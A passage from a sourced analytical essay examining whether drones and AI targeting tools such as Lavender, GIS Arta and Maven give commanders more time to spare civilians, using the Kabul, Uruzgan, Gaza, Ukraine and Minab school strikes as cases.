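McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but also said his forces had acted under "extreme time pressure", without time to establish a pattern of life. Both descriptions are partly right. The team watched the car for eight hours, but for only two minutes in the courtyard where the children were, and saw two men there. Reviewing the video later, they noticed a few other figures, partly hidden, moving in the compound. Only time spent watching that house could have shown who lived there, as Stewart and Hinds argue about pattern of life.

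The team fired when they did partly because the car had stopped, which they thought would reduce the risk to passers-by. They also feared it could reach the airport within moments. At 50 km/h, it would have needed less than four minutes to drive 3 km.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. His summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. According to Janes, he told reporters that he had no reason to doubt the original intelligence, and that the mistake was probably in linking it to that particular house and car.

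Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Because of it, extra hours of observation can make a team more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose the team gave the car a 10 percent chance of carrying a bomb. They then saw five events, such as men loading containers, and judged each to be twice as likely if the driver was a bomber. The odds would rise from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9, a probability of 78 percent. But if an aid worker's car was just as likely to produce those five events, the probability should have stayed at 10 percent.

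They still held this belief after the missile hit. According to Truthout, military analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had concluded that at least three children were dead. Central Command publicly acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike, but the Pentagon kept defending it. The Pentagon did not officially recognise the deaths until mid-September, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

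Said warned against drawing general conclusions from a "very unique" strike carried out in a hurry and under serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, and suggests that the case raises questions about the whole programme's methods. The Uruzgan strike supports that criticism, because more than a decade earlier different people had also watched civilians for hours and read ordinary behaviour as hostile, even though the convoy was driving away from the troops it supposedly threatened.

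### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Two strikes cannot show whether safe crews are more careful on average. The best-known attempt to measure this is Lewis's 2013 study for the US military, which used the military's records of significant incidents in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. He found that the rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft.

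According to figures that Gregory cites, drones released 572 of the 10,511 weapons used in those years, or about 5 percent. If the tenfold ratio applied to each weapon released, drones would have caused more than a third of the incidents. But because drones released so few weapons, a few unusually bad months could have changed the result considerably.

In his later CNA paper, Lewis attributed the difference to the way the military used drones, not to the aircraft. Drone operations had a complicated chain of command, and information did not always reach the people who needed it, as in Uruzgan. He also thought good cameras and precise missiles had given commanders a false sense of security, so they accepted weaker procedures for choosing targets. If he was right, having a safe crew and an excellent view could make a force less careful.

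Lewis cautioned that the ratio applied only to that time and setting. Drones and crewed aircraft also flew different missions, which alone could produce a large gap. Suppose 10 percent of strikes on individuals in villages harm civilians, compared with 1 percent of strikes on fighters in open country. If drones carry out 90 percent of their strikes in villages and crewed aircraft only 10 percent, then 9.1 percent of drone strikes and 1.9 percent of crewed strikes will harm civilians. Drones will appear almost five times as dangerous even if both crews are equally careful. A tenfold gap would require a sharper division of missions, a greater difference in risk between the two kinds of strike, or a real difference in how people made decisions.

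The records may also have missed more of the harm done by crewed aircraft than by drones. A drone can stay after an attack and film the survivors. In Uruzgan, observers reported seeing women within six minutes of the strike and children within 25. A fast jet may be far away by then, so the deaths it caused may go uncounted.

The biggest difficulty for the risk-removal claim is that pilots of crewed aircraft were not in much danger either. The Taliban had no air force and little ability to hit aircraft from the ground, especially high-flying jets. The comparison between drones and crewed aircraft is therefore better evidence of how the military organised its drone operations than of how fear affects pilots. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that putting a crew in Nevada is enough to protect civilians.

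Crewed jets carried out one of the worst strikes of the period, but their pilots had wanted to wait. In September 2009, a German commander in Kunduz ordered two American F-15s to bomb fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The pilots saw a crowd around the tankers and proposed a show of force to scatter the people. The commander overruled them by declaring that he had troops in contact with the enemy, although his base was 10 km away and no other coalition forces were nearby. Estimates of the civilian dead range from 60 to more than 140.

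### What soldiers want overhead

In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, particularly when friendly troops were in danger. The survey measured trust and did not compare how long pilots took to decide or how many civilians they killed, but it suggests that soldiers under fire may not value a distant crew's patience very highly.

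The type of crewed aircraft matters too. The ground commander in Uruzgan was furious when headquarters sent fast jets, because he thought helicopter crews could identify people much better than a pilot at 15,000 feet. The helicopter crews recognised that they might be shooting at civilians and stopped, but only after hitting the vehicles. Their closer view could have prevented the attack only if someone had asked them to use it before they fired.

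### Stricter rules and fewer strikes

In 2007 and 2008, NATO commanders in Afghanistan issued orders to limit civilian deaths from air strikes, with little success. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal told his forces to limit air strikes on houses and other places where strikes were likely to kill civilians. Over the next 12 months, civilian casualties attributed to US and allied forces fell by 28 percent, and deaths from air strikes by more than 33 percent, according to research that Gregory cites.

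The fall is impressive because fighting was intensifying and more American troops were arriving. Lewis found no sign that the change made the military less effective or put its own troops in more danger. Commanders also began to spend more time learning what normal life looked like in an area, and they planned operations so that soldiers would make fewer decisions under fire.

A comparison of two years cannot prove that the order caused the improvement, because the forces changed their training and tactics at the same time. One senior air commander thought the text of the order mattered less than McChrystal's daily pressure on his officers and his emphasis on tactical patience. The Kunduz and Uruzgan strikes happened during those 12 months, so the new rules did not stop every mistake. But crews in Nevada were equally safe before and after July 2009, so their safety cannot explain the change.

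Some evidence from outside Afghanistan suggests that rules made drone crews wait or give up a strike. In 2013, American forces hunting individuals in Yemen and Somalia had to identify a target with "near certainty" before attacking. *Small Footprint Operations*, a leaked Pentagon study from that year published by The Intercept, notes that this standard increased the surveillance they needed and reduced their opportunities to strike. The forces often had no American troops nearby to protect, so these operations came closer to the conditions in which the claim that removing people from danger slows decisions is most plausible.

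The study describes the rule as a constraint on operations and does not say how many civilians it spared. It also shows that watching a target for longer takes up more aircraft time. Targets in Yemen were often about 500 km from the drones' base, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000 km away. Long journeys used up about half the flight time available for surveillance. A drone that could fly for 20 hours would have had about 10 left for watching, so a commander who wanted to observe a house for two full days would have needed at least five flights. Removing the pilot's danger does not reduce the flight time needed, and a commander with several targets has to decide which ones to watch for longer.

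### How safety, rules and danger to others interact

In both Uruzgan and Kabul, a remotely piloted aircraft allowed hours of observation that a crewed aircraft might not have. The AC-130 was short of fuel and had to leave within minutes of the Predator's arrival. The risk-removal claim is right that drones can create more time, though much of that time comes from the aircraft's endurance. Crews in Nevada can also change shifts, which a tired pilot in the air cannot do.

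The Los Angeles Times report *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a Predator strike that killed American troops in Helmand province in April 2011. The drone crew were in Nevada and an analyst was in Indiana, but a Marine platoon was under fire, so the crew's own safety did not determine how they used the time. Adding analysts can reduce such errors but may slow the decision to strike, according to the version in the Press Herald. When troops are in danger, commanders may be unwilling to accept that delay.

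Danger to other people matters so much because, as in the Patriot shootdowns, there is a trade-off between the lives a mistake would take and those a correct attack would save. Suppose the people watching the Corolla feared another attack as deadly as the one three days earlier, which killed at least 183 people. They believed that a mistake would kill two men. On those figures, they should fire if the chance that the car carried a bomb was just over 1 percent (2 ÷ 185). Had they known that a mistake would kill ten people, the threshold would still have been only about 5 percent (10 ÷ 193).

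This calculation doesn't include the drone crew's lives, so removing the crew from danger doesn't change the result. The American rules required "reasonable certainty", a much stricter threshold than 1 or 5 percent, which protected civilians more than the calculation would. But a team that fears another massacre is likely to reach that certainty more easily.

Protecting the people at the airport would raise the threshold for a strike. The Americans had closed the gates for a time after the bombing. If barriers and closed gates meant that a car bomb would kill five people instead of 183, and a mistaken strike would kill ten, the threshold would rise to 67 percent (10 ÷ 15). With fewer lives at risk, the team could have watched the house for longer.

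Competition is difficult to separate from this concern for others. ISIS-K could choose when to attack, and the ground commander in Uruzgan thought the Taliban were about to surround him. In both cases an opponent seemed ready to act first, as the competition claim requires, but neither decision would have seemed as urgent if nobody had been at risk. The cases do show that a drone crew can be completely safe and still hurry to protect someone else.

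Training can help with problems that extra time does not solve. After Uruzgan, McChrystal ordered more demanding exercises and standard terms for use under stress, since calling a change of direction "flanking" can make it seem like evidence of an attack. After Kabul, Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One such procedure might be to ask an analyst to argue that the target is a civilian and let that analyst speak directly to the commander. In Uruzgan, the analysts had begun to argue this more than three hours before the helicopters fired.

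## Field reports: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Officers who approve air strikes from a target list usually work far from the target, so most are about as safe as a drone crew in Nevada. Many now have AI decision-support systems that do in minutes what once took a staff hours or days. Reports from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran give some idea of whether officers used the saved time to check targets or to attack more of them.

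### Gaza: 37,000 names and 20 seconds

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used one system to find people and another, called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), to find buildings to bomb. The Gospel identifies these buildings "almost automatically", according to an investigation that The Conversation summarises. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during fighting in 2021. The military had previously found about 50 a year.

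Reporters have described the second system, Lavender, in more detail. It scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. Someone had to choose the score above which a person counted as a militant, and a lower cut-off produced a longer list. In the first weeks of the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 people.

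According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly checking that the person was a man. At that rate, ten people working eight hours a day could get through all 37,000 names in under three days, compared with 15 months if they spent an hour on each name.

The reviews were longer at first, when staff did more checks, according to an intelligence officer identified as B., whom Common Dreams also quotes. About two weeks into the war, the army examined several hundred of the names by hand and found that Lavender was right on about 90 percent of them. It then let officers adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

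Checking a sample is a sensible way to measure a program's error rate, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked names are wrong. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 are women. Checking that each target is a man removes the 30 women and leaves 70 mistakes among 970 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 7 percent. Repeating the check would find none of the remaining 70.

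If these accounts are accurate, nearly all the saved time went to attacking more people. Some Israeli officers had wanted this before the war. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Israel's main signals intelligence unit described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to Progressive Hub.

The military did wait for men on the list to come home, and a third program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted it when they arrived. They were easier to find at home, but their families were often there too, so this waiting, unlike tactical patience, put more civilians near the target.

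Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), but this added no new witnesses. Officers who talk to reporters may also be the ones most troubled by what they saw.

The Israeli military replied that the software's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a longer reply, which the Guardian printed, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account is compatible with the claim that people made the decisions, because someone who spends 20 seconds on a name still formally decides, but it is not compatible with the claim that analysts had to examine each target independently. Israel has not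 published records of how long analysts kept each file open, which could help to settle the dispute.

### Ukraine: faster guns and jammed drones

The Times reported in 2022 that GIS Arta, a Ukrainian software program, had cut the time needed to attack a target from 20 minutes to one. A soldier or drone crew enters the target's position, and the program sends it to a suitable gun within range.

Those 19 minutes matter a great deal against a moving target, because a truck travelling at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes but only 500 metres in one. Speed also helps protect the guns, which Russian artillery may find if they stay in one place. But the figure measures only how quickly the gun crew can act on a report. It doesn't include how long the observer watched the truck before sending the report. With a faster crew, the observer could watch for five more minutes and the truck would still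 be hit sooner than before. There seem to be no published measurements of whether observers do this.

Small attack drones have since taken over much of the artillery's work. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to reach a target 10 km away, much longer than a shell takes. Its operator watches live video and can turn the drone away seconds before impact. A gun crew cannot call back a shell, so the drone operator has more time to decide.

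Jamming can take that time away by cutting the radio link, often just as the drone descends towards its target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, and jamming was one of the main reasons. On many newer drones, the operator picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, even if the link fails.

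Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in 2025, reported that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit that needs almost seven drones for each hit at 15 percent needs between one and two at 75 percent. This is reason enough to adopt the software, even for an army in no hurry. The software doesn't make the drone fly faster, so the last kilometre takes 36 seconds with or without it.

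The guidance moves the last human decision earlier. If an operator selects a truck from a kilometre away and then loses the link, nobody can stop the attack during those 36 seconds, even if a child walks up to the truck. The operator loses that decision time because of jamming, not because a commander is impatient. Both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable keeps the operator in control until impact but doesn't speed up the decision, so it would be a poor substitute for autonomy if armies mainly wanted autonomy to decide faster.

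The Russian V2U, which reportedly selects targets by itself, is an exception, and others may follow. But Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of camouflaged targets. Weak recognition still gives armies a practical reason to leave the choice of target to a person when the communications link allows it.

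Extra time protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson. The operators were at a distance and could see on video whom they were attacking.

### Maven in the Iran war

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied heavily on the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the distance, fuel and time for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same map. Language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about the data and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

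People who spoke to the Washington Post said that before the war Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, carried by Oman Observer). Both accounts can be true, because Maven contains many programs besides Claude.

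Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not say how those people used the time saved. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in the war.

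Official totals show that the pace slowed. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 12 | About 4,500 | About 410 |
| Days 13 to 38 | About 7,500 | About 290 |

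On the first day, US forces worked from a target list that Central Command had kept for years, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Maven may have helped staff rank those targets and match them to weapons, but they did not need it to discover most of them. So the first day may be a weaker example of software producing more attacks than it looks, even though CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

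The later figures fit the idea of software-driven targeting less well. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which helped to develop Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and language models to 5,000. After the first day, US forces struck less than a tenth of that number. Something else must have limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. Staff could therefore have used Maven's spare capacity to check targets without reducing the number of strikes, but no public record shows whether they did.

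### Who checked the targets in Iran

No official has said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent on each. The Washington Post's sources described only the procedure, in which staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) adds that reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

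A thorough review of the opening day's targets would not have needed an enormous staff. Over two eight-hour days, 21 people could have spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, or 63 people an hour on each. Some targets need far more time, and analysts with the right knowledge may have been scarce. But the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades and knew roughly when this one would begin.

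The military had also cut staff dedicated to protecting civilians. At a Senate hearing, Cooper confirmed that Central Command's team for this work had gone from ten people to one, a cut that The Intercept (2026) links to wider reductions across the department. He said the other nine still worked on reducing civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. Former personnel told ProPublica that the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The cut is hard to reconcile with a plan to use the time saved by AI for more checks, though it does not prove that anyone reviewed targets less carefully.

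### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The building had once been part of a naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American targeting records did not reflect the change.

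In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that their information on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The alerts were part of the software platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

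If CNN's sources are right, people disregarded accurate information from a computer, as they had on the Vincennes. Their account is the most direct evidence from any of the three wars that commanders gave up a check to save time, but the sources are anonymous and the commanders' side is not public.

A short delay might have saved most of the children even if nobody had corrected the records. The bombing had begun about an hour before the strike, and parents were already hurrying to the school to collect their children. Commanders could also have left out the doubtful targets and struck the others on schedule. If 100 of the 1,000 targets carried warnings, for example, they could have hit the other 900 and spent the next day checking the 100.

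### What inquiries have found about AI's part

Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the strike on the school, according to the New York Times. Officials told the newspaper in March that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, also blamed analysts who had missed changes in the satellite pictures. The sources thought the compound had probably been on an American list long before the war.

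Klare describes the preliminary findings differently. He writes that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also says AI's role in the strike is unclear.

These accounts agree that the records were out of date, but they differ on whether Maven only stored the old entry or also helped turn it into a target for the first day. The difference matters because when a program ranks thousands of old entries, a reviewer may take a high ranking as fresh evidence that a site is still military, even though the ranking depends on the same old record and nobody has examined it again.

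The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late October 2026. The officer leading it submitted findings in April, according to Cohen, but Central Command kept them. A US official told him that publication was delayed because failures that went back years needed further investigation. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The official replied that the independent inquiry had replaced that review.

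The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. That finding concerns responsibility for attacking a civilian building and doesn't establish what the software did.

### The military case for faster analysis

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has made the best argument that software can leave more time for judgment. Before such systems, he said, his staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst working a ten-hour day had 18 minutes for analysis. If software removed nine-tenths of the gathering, the analyst would have about nine hours for analysis, 30 times as long.

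Manual work also causes mistakes. Georgetown University researchers cited in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described targeting without Maven as inefficient and prone to error, because staff had to collect data, seek permission and match weapons by hand. A clerk who copies coordinates between several systems may swap two digits, and the person who makes the final decision may miss the error, however seriously they take the moral stakes.

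The US Army's stated goal for Maven leaves room for restraint because it counts dismissing a target as a decision. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the NGA, said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The cycle-time measure in the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy doesn't make that allowance. But one commander making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, and if a team of 20 divided them equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. The goal is plausible only if software settles most cases or most decisions are easy.

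An armed force can also use the saved time to employ fewer people. In exercises, an Army team of about 20 using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This gain in efficiency gives each remaining analyst no extra time to think.

The clearest documented case of software being used to check targets came after the school strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

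Supporters of military AI have long said it could make these changes, which seem well suited to the problem. The school had a website, and a program could check every address on a target list against public maps overnight. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want such automatic checks, with a person reviewing anything unusual. Today's AI models can read far more public information about a building than an analyst with a long list can.

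Even after the changes, Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases by itself, so the old error can return unless someone fixes the record. Commanders can also ignore new warnings, as they reportedly ignored the earlier ones. No published figures show how many targets the improved system has flagged or how many strikes commanders have cancelled as a result.

### Who set the pace

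The kind of time pressure differed between the wars, and also between targets in the same war.

| Target | Why time was short | Kind of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected militants at home in Gaza | Commanders wanted more targets, though a man could also leave | Mostly induced |
| Vehicles and guns near the front in Ukraine | They move, and the enemy shoots back | Mostly inherent |
| Mobile missile launchers in Iran | They can fire or drive away | Partly inherent |
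| Fixed buildings in Iran | Commanders wanted the lists ready for the first day | Induced |

The competition claim fits Ukraine best. Each side's guns and drones are within the other's reach, so a crew that waits may lose both the target and its own position. The claim also partly fits the opening of the Iran war. Cooper said AI helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Iran's missile and drone launches fell rapidly after the first four days. If early strikes on launchers contributed to that drop, speed probably saved lives among the people Iran was firing at.

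This reasoning applies less to a fixed compound like the one in Minab, although boats or people based there might have left. The United States also chose when to start the war, so it largely set any deadline for target lists itself.

In Gaza, Hamas could fire rockets and attack troops, but Abraham's sources described superiors who wanted a longer list of targets, not a race to strike a particular man before he acted. The short reviews therefore support the idea that organisations use the time they save to add targets. They give much weaker support to the claim that competition speeds up decisions.

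The three wars offer little support for the risk-removal claim's prediction that people out of danger will take longer to decide. The Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on a name and the American commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings were probably in much less danger than a gun crew in eastern Ukraine. But targets that a careful reviewer rejected seldom make the news, just as correct decisions in air defence seldom prompt an investigation, so the reports may miss cases where people out of danger did take their time.

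### No matching war without AI

The ideal way to measure AI's effect on these decisions would be to compare the same war with and without it. The nearest available comparison is in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017 after more than a decade of covert operations. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

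This is a useful challenge to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it cannot show that AI caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The number of strikes aided by Maven is classified, so nobody outside the government can compare those strikes with others. The 2017 software was also far weaker than today's.

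Shabibi also describes a Syrian case in which AI added a target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and has not released the results of a second review.

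American special forces were on the ground about 300 metres away, so the commander had reason to fear an approaching vehicle. Maven alerted him to it earlier, which could in principle have left more time for a warning or a closer look. The published account does not include how long he waited or what he checked.

Better evidence probably already exists. Maven combines finding a target, choosing a weapon and ordering a strike in one system, which may well record when each user opened a file and approved it. The Pentagon could publish the median review time and the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected without naming any targets.
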